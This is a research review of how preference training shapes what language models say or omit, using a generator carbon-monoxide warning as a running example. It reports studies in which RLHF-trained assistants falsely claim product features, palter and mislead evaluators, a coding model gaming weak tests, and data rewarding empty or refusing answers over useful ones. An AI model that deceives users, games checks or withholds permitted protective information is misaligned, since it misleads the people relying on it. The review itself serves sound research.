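Labellers' choices look different when the instructions ask about harm. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers have used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, released in 2022, to train more than 200 models. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, Anthropic asked crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) to seek advice from a model and choose the more helpful of two answers, considering quality, comprehensiveness and accuracy. For the harmless part, Anthropic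 asked them to provoke the model into harmful replies and identify the more harmful of two. It told them to consider only harmfulness but did not define harm.

Chehbouni and colleagues examined the winning answers in the harmless part. They read 400 conversations to draw up three categories, then sorted a random tenth of the 42,000 winning answers by hand.

| What the winning answer did | Share of 4,200 |
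|---|---|
| Refused on safety grounds, or explained the harm and gave advice | 11.8% |
| Failed to answer: nonsense, a repeated question, "I don't understand" | 44.5% |
| Complied with the harmful request or expressed harmful views | 43.7% |

Labellers chose the harmful answers because the alternatives were worse. They chose the failed answers over toxic ones, which Chehbouni and colleagues call understandable. But failed answers outnumber acceptable ones by nearly four to one, so a reward model trained on this part of the data gets far more examples of labellers preferring empty answers than useful explanations. If somebody asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas, an answer that explains the danger and one that misunderstands the question could both pass as harmless, and the labels provide few examples that would teach the model to prefer the explanation.

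This is the most direct evidence in any of these audits that labels can reward leaving information out, but it has limits. The researchers did the sorting themselves, and only one of them read each conversation. The models that wrote the answers were also weak by current standards, and a newer model would produce less nonsense for labellers to choose. The instructions are a more lasting problem, because labellers told to consider only harm have no reason to give credit for a warning.

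By contrast, users of LMArena, a public website where people compare chatbots' answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found this in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, using an automatic method they developed to describe in plain language what a preference dataset favours. When they relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance.

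Those votes would push a model towards giving out information that can be misused, while the choices in Anthropic's harmless part would often push it towards saying nothing. The difference may come from the people, the instructions or the prompts, all of which differ between the datasets. If developers trained a model on both sources, its behaviour would depend partly on the proportions they chose during curation.

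### Which labellers to keep

Developers often discard labels that look unreliable to improve data quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this can change the conclusion the data supports.

Labellers sometimes disagree with their own earlier ratings. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one labeller rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, contains pairs of requests that mean the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a labeller's two ratings of such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

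The more consistent half of the PluriHarms labellers rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labellers, the average harm rating rose, and the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

The stricter labels aren't clearly better. Someone who rates almost every request above 90 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from how the researchers measured it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Stricter labels might well make a model decline more dangerous requests, and perhaps also more innocent ones that sound dangerous. The ratings cover only requests, so they can't show how the same labellers would treat a missing warning.

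Consistent labellers can also follow different rules. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to infer each labeller's rules from their labels alone in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of a model's replies in 350 conversations, most of them provocative. For each person, the researchers fitted a short set of if-then rules based on what a conversation contained, such as a user asking for advice or a model changing the subject. They compared these rules with a set fitted to experts' labels.

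Oesterling and colleagues give examples of replies that the experts had called safe but some labellers marked unsafe. Some labellers had misunderstood the task and marked a reply unsafe because the user's words were offensive. Others did so because the model changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, and a third group because the model asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

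Each of these habits could affect the protective information a model gives. Labellers who penalise a change of subject might encourage the model to state the danger openly. Labellers who penalise follow-up questions might discourage it from asking whether the garage is attached to the house, which it may need to know to give the right warning. Labellers who react to the user's words might reject a careful answer about poisoning because the question mentions poison.

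Labels also varied with the labellers' backgrounds. In one conversation, the model suggested tea for a cough. Labellers with a college education tended to mark the reply unsafe, as possible medical advice, while those with a high school education or less tended to mark it safe. Most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority considered safe, and a majority vote would erase those objections. Oesterling and colleagues warn against treating such differences as effects of identity. Their if-then rules are also approximate, and reproduced 71–83% of the labels in a validation test on labels from language models.

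The problem remains when language models do the labelling. Five models labelled answers about drugs and weapons, and each pair disagreed on 10–20% of the answers.

### Hazards that nobody asked about

All these audits examine answers that people compared. Whether a danger came up in those answers depends on the prompts, which crowdworkers also wrote for the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the prompts in the harmless part into ten topics. Four concern violence or crime, including drugs and theft, and two concern abusive language, one of them specifically racism. The others are sex, privacy, pranks that could hurt someone, and prompts unlikely to draw out anything harmful. None of the ten is about accidents at home or first aid. Crowdworkers had no definition of "harmful" and mostly took it to mean racist, violent or illegal.

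The topics in the helpful part included cooking, history and holidays. The only topic that appeared in both parts was general talk between the crowdworkers and the model. Someone looking for protective information would therefore have to look under harmless-sounding topics. A conversation about cooking might involve undercooked chicken or a baby who could choke on melon, but readers can't tell that from the topic label.

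This method can't find a missing hazard, because it sorts only the text that exists. The approach of Movva and colleagues has the same limitation. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that five to ten concepts, such as whether an answer has several paragraphs with headings, account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. Carbon monoxide could not be one of these concepts if no answer mentioned it.

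An auditor would need a list of hazards from outside the dataset, perhaps from poison centres or fire services. They could search the prompts for each hazard and count the pairs in which only one answer gave the critical item, but there might still be too few pairs. The Helpful and Harmless dataset has roughly 156,000 comparisons, given that the 42,000 in the harmless part are about 27% of the total. If one in 10,000 concerned generator fumes, the auditor would find about 16, well short of the roughly 400 needed to detect a 55% preference.

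None of these audits measured what labellers knew about everyday dangers, such as the risk of death from running a generator in a garage. DICES records its labellers' age, gender, education and ethnicity. The people who judged four of the five traits for Bharadwaj and colleagues lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had passed a test for AI labelling work.

Companies' private datasets may be better in this respect, since a developer can pay for prompts on chosen topics and hire specialists to judge them, but they may also be worse. Outsiders can't check because, according to Lambert, no open model has been released with its full human preference data. Much of the public evidence comes from data that is several years old.

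Even a clear preference in the labels may have little effect on the finished model. In MultiPref, labellers favoured Markdown about as strongly as they favoured length. When Ferrara and colleagues trained a small model on those labels with DPO, its answers grew by 96 tokens, or about a third, but the share with Markdown rose by only 3.5 percentage points, which was within the variation between training runs. Nobody could have predicted from the win rates which preference would change the model more.

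## What changes when the same model is trained on preferences

Testing a model before and after preference training comes closer to showing what the training causes than auditing the labels does. In some of these tests, the model's answers covered more after training, while in others the tuned model stopped reporting facts that were in its prompt.

### Answers that cover more

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this kind at OpenAI, described in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts by imitating human-written summaries, then trained them further on labellers' choices between summaries. Labellers rated the results for accuracy, coherence, overall quality and coverage (how much of the post's important information the summary kept). The models trained on choices did better on every measure, and the gain was especially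 large for coverage. The labellers could read the original post, so they could see what a summary left out.

An open question has no source text to check the answer against. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 and Meta's tuned version, Llama 2 Chat, on 434 short questions about controversial subjects and 50 requests for information or advice, such as how to manage one's time.

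Like earlier studies, this one found that tuned models give less varied answers. When each model answered the same question several times, the share of words its answers had in common was two to three times as high for the chat model as for the base model. That could mean that tuning suppresses useful information, or only that it removes rubbish.

To find out which, Lake and colleagues drew five base answers for every chat answer and measured how much of each base answer the chat answer covered. They counted shared words and had GPT-4 rate coverage from 1 (the base answer contains completely new information) to 5 (it adds nothing). GPT-4 also rated how helpful each base answer was. If tuning had suppressed useful content, many base answers should have been both helpful and poorly covered, but few were. Base answers with material missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, and one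 was a fragment of JSON, a data format.

The chat model's answers were also about 11 times as long as the base model's on the controversial questions and nearly four times as long on the others. The base model usually argued for yes or for no, while the chat model often presented both sides. The researchers conclude that tuning combines information from several base answers into one long answer. If that held for the generator question, the chat model would always include a carbon monoxide warning that the base model gave only occasionally.

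This test could easily miss a lost warning, though. If the base model warns about carbon monoxide in 10% of its answers, five samples will include a warning only 41% of the time. GPT-4 also rated answers as a whole, so it might give a low helpfulness score to a base answer that told the owner to keep the generator out of the garage but never said where to put it. The loss of that warning would then look harmless. Lake and colleagues add that they tested only small models on two English datasets, and that they could not examine information the base model lacked.

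They also tried to get the chat model's answers from the base model without training, by giving it sample answers and a summary of what the chat model had said. On the 50 open-ended questions, the best of five attempts had about as many words in common with a chat answer as two chat answers have with each other (0.33 against 0.34, where 1 means identical vocabulary). They take this as evidence that tuning mainly selects from what a base model can already write. But the summary supplied much of the content, and the test checked only whether the base model could reproduce the chat model's answers. It would not detect a warning that the base model writes and the chat model leaves out.

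### Answers that leave out the awkward fact

Training had a very different effect in a simulated shop. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to advise customers choosing between three products, such as televisions. The assistant could see a table of each product's features, but the customer could not. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and picked the better of two conversations. The researchers collected 11,000 of these choices for each type of advice.

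They varied when the customer judged. In the usual arrangement, it judged as soon as the conversation ended. In the other, which they call hindsight simulation, it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement. They scored each purchase by its true value to the customer: −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

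When the customer judged immediately, its satisfaction rose throughout training while the true value of its purchases fell below zero. When it judged in hindsight, satisfaction and true value both rose. Then 200 people shopped with the help of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, one on immediate judgments and the other on hindsight judgments.

| Measured on human shoppers | Assistant trained on immediate judgements | Assistant trained on hindsight judgements |
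|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people were almost equally happy with both assistants. A labeller who rated these conversations as soon as they ended would not have rated the honest assistant any higher for its honesty.

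Hindsight worked well here because an unsuitable product always became apparent. Many people who run a generator too close to a window will not be harmed, and they would still rate the short answer highly a week later. For rare dangers, the simulation would have to include occasional poisonings, or someone would have to tell the judge about the risk.

Most of the same researchers later looked closely at what the models trained on immediate judgements told customers. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took the cheapest of the three products and set the feature the customer wanted to present, absent or unspecified in the assistant's table. They ran 3,600 of these scenarios. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

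| Assistant's table | Assistant's claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absent | Absent | 61.9% | 25.8% |
| Feature absent | Present | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Feature unspecified | Uncertain | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Feature unspecified | Present | 20.9% | 84.5% |

Llama-2-7B changed in the same direction. The table was in the prompt both times, so the model had the same information before and after training. The researchers also asked the model directly whether the product had the feature, and concluded that training had changed its tendency to report the facts more than its grasp of them.

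The change in the last row multiplies the odds of a false claim by about 21. Under the formula that Shapira and colleagues start from, with β at 10, a simulated customer who preferred the false claim in only about 57.5% of comparisons would produce this change. The true β in this experiment may have been quite different, but the calculation shows that a weak preference can cause a large change in behaviour.

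Many of those claims were outright falsehoods. The researchers also measured paltering, misleading someone with true statements that leave out something essential. In one example, a customer asks for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before training, Llama-3-8B correctly named a $302 vacuum. Afterwards, it recommended a $268 one that "may meet your requirement", described it as bagless and good value, and didn't mention that its filter type was unspecified.

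Paltering in the shop rose by 57.8% after training, although Liang and colleagues don't specify whether that means percentage points or a relative increase. With other kinds of misleading language held constant, an answer that paltered lowered the value of the customer's purchase by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards. Paltering rose by only 7.9% and 4.1% on two sets of questions from outside the shop, so the effect was mostly limited to tasks close to the one the models had trained on.

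Paltering is hard to measure. The researchers used a language model to detect it, and compared the model's judgments on 30 answers with those of ten people per answer. The people barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the model matched their majority 70% of the time. The figures for claims about features are more reliable because the researchers knew the right answer for those.

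The shop test was also deliberately difficult. The researchers chose the cheapest product because selling it would please the customer most, which put honesty in conflict with customer satisfaction. The customer whose choices shaped the models was a language model. Human labellers may be harder to please with a vague promise, and few questions people ask an assistant involve a sale.

### A dispute over misled evaluators

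*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge a model's answers less accurately after the model is trained with RLHF. In one task, a version of Llama-2-7B had to choose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs.

The researchers trained the reading model with PPO against two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. The coding model received a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. People then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

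| Task | Wrong answers people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved more of the answers in all three cases, but the answers were correct hardly more often. Some arguments for a wrong choice now quoted only the parts of the story that supported it, which is a form of omission. Others supported it with invented statistics. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried.

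Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code behind this experiment and argue, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that much of the result comes from faults in the set-up. The training code cut each story to 482 tokens. When the reviewers asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. When the reviewers ran the original code, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

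They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with Llama 3.1 8B, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the shortened stories but used the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the shortened stories can't be the only cause of the original decline.

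The reviewers, Chandna and colleagues, did not repeat the human evaluation or examine the task-specific version. They found that the code for the programming task had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They do not reject that result, however, and would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of it. They also accept that training on approval can reward misleading answers, and note that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

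Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that popular training software often shortens inputs, and say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long text. They still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended. The reviewers object that the original paper doesn't mention shortening the inputs or withholding the story.

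Of the two faults, the reward model's lack of access to the story is a realistic condition for testing omission, because the reward model can't tell that something important is missing, much like a labeller who has never heard of generator fumes. But a model that sees only a tenth of the story usually has no correct answer to leave out, so its persuasive wrong answers are poor evidence of withheld knowledge. The human judges did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment can't show how often ordinary RLHF would have the same effect.

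### The part played by imitation

Llama 2 Chat went through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so comparing it with its base model can't separate their effects. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B after each stage. They used about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, first training each model to imitate the preferred answers, then continuing with either PPO or DPO.

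On TruthfulQA, 817 multiple-choice questions that test whether a model picks the true answer, accuracy fell by an average of 25% over the whole process. Most of the fall came during imitation, before the models had learned anything from the rejected answers.

One of the comparisons suggests how imitation could also teach a model to leave things out. A user asks whether it is better to steal from a convenience store in the morning or at night. The rejected answer discusses security cameras and how many people are around. The chosen answer claims to know nothing about stealing from convenience stores. Few people would want the rejected answer, but a model that imitates the chosen one learns to claim ignorance of things it may well know.

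Chehbouni and colleagues found many failed answers among the winners in this dataset, which creates a similar problem. These answers beat toxic ones, but imitation discards the toxic answers and presents the failed ones as examples to copy. Developers who fine-tune on the winners may therefore teach a model to withhold answers more often than the labellers wanted.

Training on this dataset made the models better at recognising immoral acts. Before training, they failed to recognise 56.8% of the immoral acts described to them, and this fell to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. Toxic language changed little, but agreement with stereotypes more than doubled. Li and colleagues suggest this increase may reflect a general habit of agreeing with the user.

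These models are small and old, and TruthfulQA has them choose from a set of given answers. A lower score means that a model chose false statements more often, but it doesn't measure what the model would leave out when writing its own answer. The study is better evidence about which training stage causes a change than about what models leave out.

### Changing what graders reward

Developers can also keep the same model and change how its responses are graded. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI achieved an F1 score of 97.1 with their rule-based rewards, compared with 91.7 from training on human safety labels.

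F1 here combines the share of answers that avoid unsafe content with the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse, and it falls if either is low. A score of 97.1 means that both shares were above 94%, whereas with a score of 91.7 one of them could have been as low as 85%. Written rules therefore reduced the conflict between caution and usefulness. But a reply with advice to put the generator under an awning and no warning about fumes counts as a success on both measures, because it contains no forbidden content and isn't a refusal.

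*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), describes how OpenAI later changed its training to grade what an answer contains instead of whether the model should have refused. The reward multiplies a score for safety by a score for helpfulness, so an unsafe answer gets little reward however useful it is. A safe answer gets more if it helps the user, for example by offering a safer alternative.

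The researchers compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model that OpenAI trained to either comply or refuse. They also compared the two training methods in a controlled experiment. GPT-5's newer method made answers more helpful overall and safer on dual-use requests, where the same facts could be used harmlessly or harmfully. When the model gave an unsafe answer, the content was less severe.

This should help when information that protects people overlaps with information that can be misused. If a user asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas, a model trained to refuse might tell them nothing, while one trained this way could be rewarded for listing the products never to mix and leaving out how to produce the gas in quantity. The benefit is less certain when the user doesn't mention a danger. The reply about the awning would probably pass the safety check, and it would lose marks for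 helpfulness only if the grader expected a warning.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than they seem to, because their graders could check different things.

| Experiment | What the grader could check | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | The summary and the whole post | Better coverage |
| Lake and colleagues | The answer and the labeller's own knowledge | Longer answers, little useful content missing |
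| Liang and colleagues, immediate judgement | The conversation, but not the product | Purchases worth −0.16 |
| Liang and colleagues, hindsight | The conversation and whether the product was suitable | Purchases worth 0.43 |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | The argument, but not the story | More wrong answers accepted |
| Chandna and colleagues | The argument and the story | Accuracy up from 49% to 72% |

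Training improved answers when the grader could see what was missing, and made them worse when an omission or a false claim could pass unnoticed. This matches Lang and colleagues' theory about judges who see only part of a situation. Most rows also differ in other ways, such as model, task and measure, so the pattern across the whole table is only suggestive. The two shop rows are the best evidence because the researchers changed only what the customer knew when judging. The rerun of the reading task also gives some support. With the same model and prompts, accuracy reached 72% with the full story and stayed near chance without it, but in the second case neither the model nor its grader had the story.

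Whether preference training rewards completeness also depends on the task. A summary that drops a main point is plainly worse. On a controversial question, a second point of view makes an answer look thorough. In the shop, the missing fact was bad news, and mentioning it could have lost the assistant its customer's approval.

The carbon monoxide warning has something in common with each of these. It makes the answer longer, which labellers usually favour. It is also slightly unwelcome, because it rules out the garage and other convenient dry places. A labeller who knows about the fumes can notice that the warning is missing, but one who doesn't know has the same problem as the customer who can't see the product table. The shop experiment suggests that training could remove the warning if most labellers didn't know about the fumes, although the customer in that experiment had asked about the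 missing feature, whereas nobody asks about fumes.

None of these researchers counted warnings before and after training. Liang and colleagues came closest with BullshitEval, one of their two question sets from outside the shop. One of its scenarios is about a health supplement that manufacturers have not fully tested and that may have mild side effects. They report how often the tuned model used each kind of misleading language across all 2,400 scenarios, but not how often it mentioned the side effects. The 2026 rerun by Chandna and colleagues measured only reading comprehension. In the vacuum cleaner example, the assistant explained before training that a HEPA filter matters to people with allergies or asthma, but its recommendation after training left out this health information.

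## Whether the knowledge is gone or only unsaid

Training may have erased the health information about HEPA filters from the shop assistant's weights, or only made the assistant less likely to mention it. Researchers can't tell which from its answer alone, so they test for the information in other ways or examine what happens inside the model.

### How researchers look for missing knowledge

The simplest way to test whether a model still has the knowledge is to change the form of the question. A model that refuses an open question about a virus may still pick the right answer from four options when none of them is a refusal. Changing who seems to be asking can also work, since a model may give a doctor a fact that it leaves out for a patient. If the model gives a fact in one version and omits it in another, it still has the knowledge.

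A good score on such a test doesn't always prove knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, they presented the options separately and measured the probability the model assigned to each.

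Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain that information, even if it never appears in the model's output.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. A probe may pick up a pattern that the model doesn't use when it writes. One way to check is to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

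### What tuning changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used these methods to find out how DPO makes a model less toxic. They used GPT2-medium, a small early model, to generate an ordinary and a toxic continuation for each of 24,576 prompts from Wikipedia, then trained it with DPO to prefer the ordinary ones. No labellers took part. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme language, the model's average toxicity score, measured by an automated tool, fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

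Lee and colleagues had already found weights that make insults and swear words more likely whenever they are active. DPO training hardly changed these weights. Throughout the model, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights was above 0.99, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. But many tiny changes in earlier layers together made the model activate the toxic weights much less. The researchers conclude that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

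They suspect that this happens because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which discourages large changes to any one weight.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with artificial tasks in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). In one task, a model that could count one letter in a string learned to count another. In the new training examples, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could keep counting the old letter and add a constant. The researchers call such an added step a wrapper. A simple probe could still read the original count from the model's activations, even though the model no longer output it.

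Jain and colleagues also found that later training can bring suppressed abilities back. However, they used ordinary fine-tuning, and neither they nor Lee and colleagues studied whether a chat assistant had lost a fact.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports a comparison closer to commercial practice, in which Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and the chat version of each received 500 safe and unsafe instructions. Safety tuning separated the activations for safe and unsafe instructions into more distinct clusters. A model that sorts requests this way can keep its knowledge and still refuse to use it. It could also put a harmless question in the unsafe cluster and refuse to answer it.

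### Stored facts, truth and refusal

The most direct evidence about facts comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They compared base models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with the finished chat models and with versions that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

To locate a fact, they asked the model to judge pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They then reran the false statement many times, each time replacing the activations for one token at one layer with those from the true statement. If a replacement moved the model's answer from false towards true, that location helped the model use the fact.

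The maps of these locations were almost identical before and after tuning. For the Llama models, the correlation between the base and chat versions' maps was at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. Du and colleagues set weak effects to zero before comparing the maps, so the figure mostly describes where the strongest effects occur. One of the seven sets came from text that developers had used for fine-tuning, and it gave the same result.

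Copying activations from a base model into its tuned version almost always worked, but copying them in the other direction often failed. The researchers conclude that tuned models still use the base model's representations of facts and also develop new ones.

They also trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. A probe trained on the base Llama model was about as accurate on the chat model as a probe trained on the chat model itself, differing by less than four percentage points on each of six sets of statements.

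Tuning changed refusal much more. The base Llama model refused 21% of harmful requests, and the chat model refused 98%. For each model, the researchers found a pattern of activations associated with refusing, then added it while the model was answering harmless requests. The chat model refused every request when they added its own pattern, but only 8% when they added the base model's.

Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes how a model represents refusal, although one of their results fits less well. In the version with only supervised fine-tuning, the base model's pattern still caused refusals 85% of the time. A different group made that version with different data, so it isn't an earlier stage of Meta's chat model, and we can't use the two results to tell when the change happens.

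The findings suggest that tuning mostly leaves simple facts in place. But the statements were about topics such as cities, numbers, translations and inventors, and none of the sets was about hazards. The model also only had to judge whether each statement was true, rather than recall the fact itself. A model might correctly mark "Generators give off carbon monoxide" as true, yet fail to mention it when an owner asks how to keep rain off a generator.

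### Filtering text before pretraining

If tuning leaves knowledge in the weights, developers who want a model to lack it have to act before tuning. O'Brien and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, removed text about dual-use biology from the pretraining data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

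A language model compiled a list of terms from 24,453 papers and other documents related to the WMDP-Bio questions. The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the main training documents and 9.4% of those in a final stage that used more specialised text. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and restored those classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed in that stage to 5%.

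The unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio questions. When the researchers scored each option separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no loss of ability outside biology.

The filtered models also resisted relearning. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, the models held up more than ten times as long as those with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Such safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the added safeguards but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

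Slow relearning is evidence that knowledge is absent, because a model that had only learned to bypass its knowledge should recover it quickly, as Jain and colleagues' models did. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms, and that different training might have recovered more.

They also tried teaching the models false biology by adding altered versions of the documents. This did little to suppress the knowledge and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

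A model can use a fact it is given even if that fact is absent from its weights. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered biology questions well. A search tool could therefore restore a missing safety warning, but could also supply the information the developers filtered out.

The stronger filter can't distinguish documents by purpose. One of its terms, "pathogen", could appear in a paper on altering viruses or in advice on preventing infection. The researchers deliberately removed too much text rather than too little, and warn that this might affect the models in ways that standard tests don't detect. They did not measure how much protective information was lost.

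By 2025, several leading developers had said that they filtered pretraining data for harmful content. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had published precise details of what it removed or how it checked the results.

### Putting knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one model without the knowledge, so a developer who also wants a complete version for approved researchers must train it separately. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent alternatives, SGTM (2025) and GRAM (2026). Both confine chosen knowledge to particular parts of a model during pretraining so that developers can remove or restrict those parts later, but both require training from scratch.

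Jin and colleagues' own method, REX, works on a finished mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models they used, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight at a time.

REX adds eight new experts to each layer. During training, text on the hazardous subject updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the old ones and is processed without the new ones. The router learns to send hazardous material to the new experts. The developers then remove these experts and apply RMU, a conventional unlearning method, to what remains. The table compares the WMDP-Bio scores of REX with those of RMU used alone.

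| Model | Original | REX | REX after further training | RMU | RMU after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

The further training used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, from which the researchers had removed the life sciences. RMU's scores still rose steeply, so much of the knowledge it seemed to have removed was still in the weights. REX held up better, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept the new experts attached during the further training and removed them before testing. The results therefore don't show how well the public version would hold up if somebody else trained it.

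When Jin and colleagues put the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model, its score rose back from 32.4% to 80.8%. This is good evidence that those experts held the knowledge. The separation was less complete in Intern-S2, where removing the experts lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. The score fell further to 29.6%, mostly because of the unlearning step.

General ability also fell, with Qwen3.5 dropping from 82.4% to 77.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions but account for 57–75% of the loss across the three models. Qwen3.5's accuracy on those subjects therefore fell by roughly 20 to 26 percentage points. A model that has lost this much related knowledge may also have lost facts that would help a patient.

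Qwen3.5's MMLU score fell less, by 1.7 points, when the researchers removed knowledge about cyberattacks. Its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions stayed close to chance after further training.

### Why a model may need some bad text

Filtering seems to work less well against bad habits than against specialised knowledge. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on the same amount of clean web text. They then varied the share of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts, from 0% to 25%. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minorities and people with disabilities.

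| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means shifting a model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text. The model trained with 4chan text was initially more toxic than the one trained without it, but was less toxic after every treatment. Probes also identified toxic text slightly more accurately from the activations of a model trained with 4chan text. Li and colleagues think that exposure to 4chan gave the model a more distinct concept of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress. The benefit began to shrink when 4chan text made up more than about 10–15% of the training data.

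O'Brien and colleagues suggest how this can be true even though their own filtering worked so well. Being abusive requires no precise information, and a model can learn it from many sources, whereas a laboratory technique is exact and appears in few documents, so a filter can remove most of what the model would need to learn it. They present this as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet tested both kinds of filtering on the same models.

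To give a useful warning, an assistant needs both knowledge, such as the fact that generators give off carbon monoxide, and a habit of mentioning dangers that nobody asked about. If developers removed every description of poisoning from the training text, the assistant might lose that fact, and the habit might also become harder to teach.

### When the reasoning contains what the answer omits

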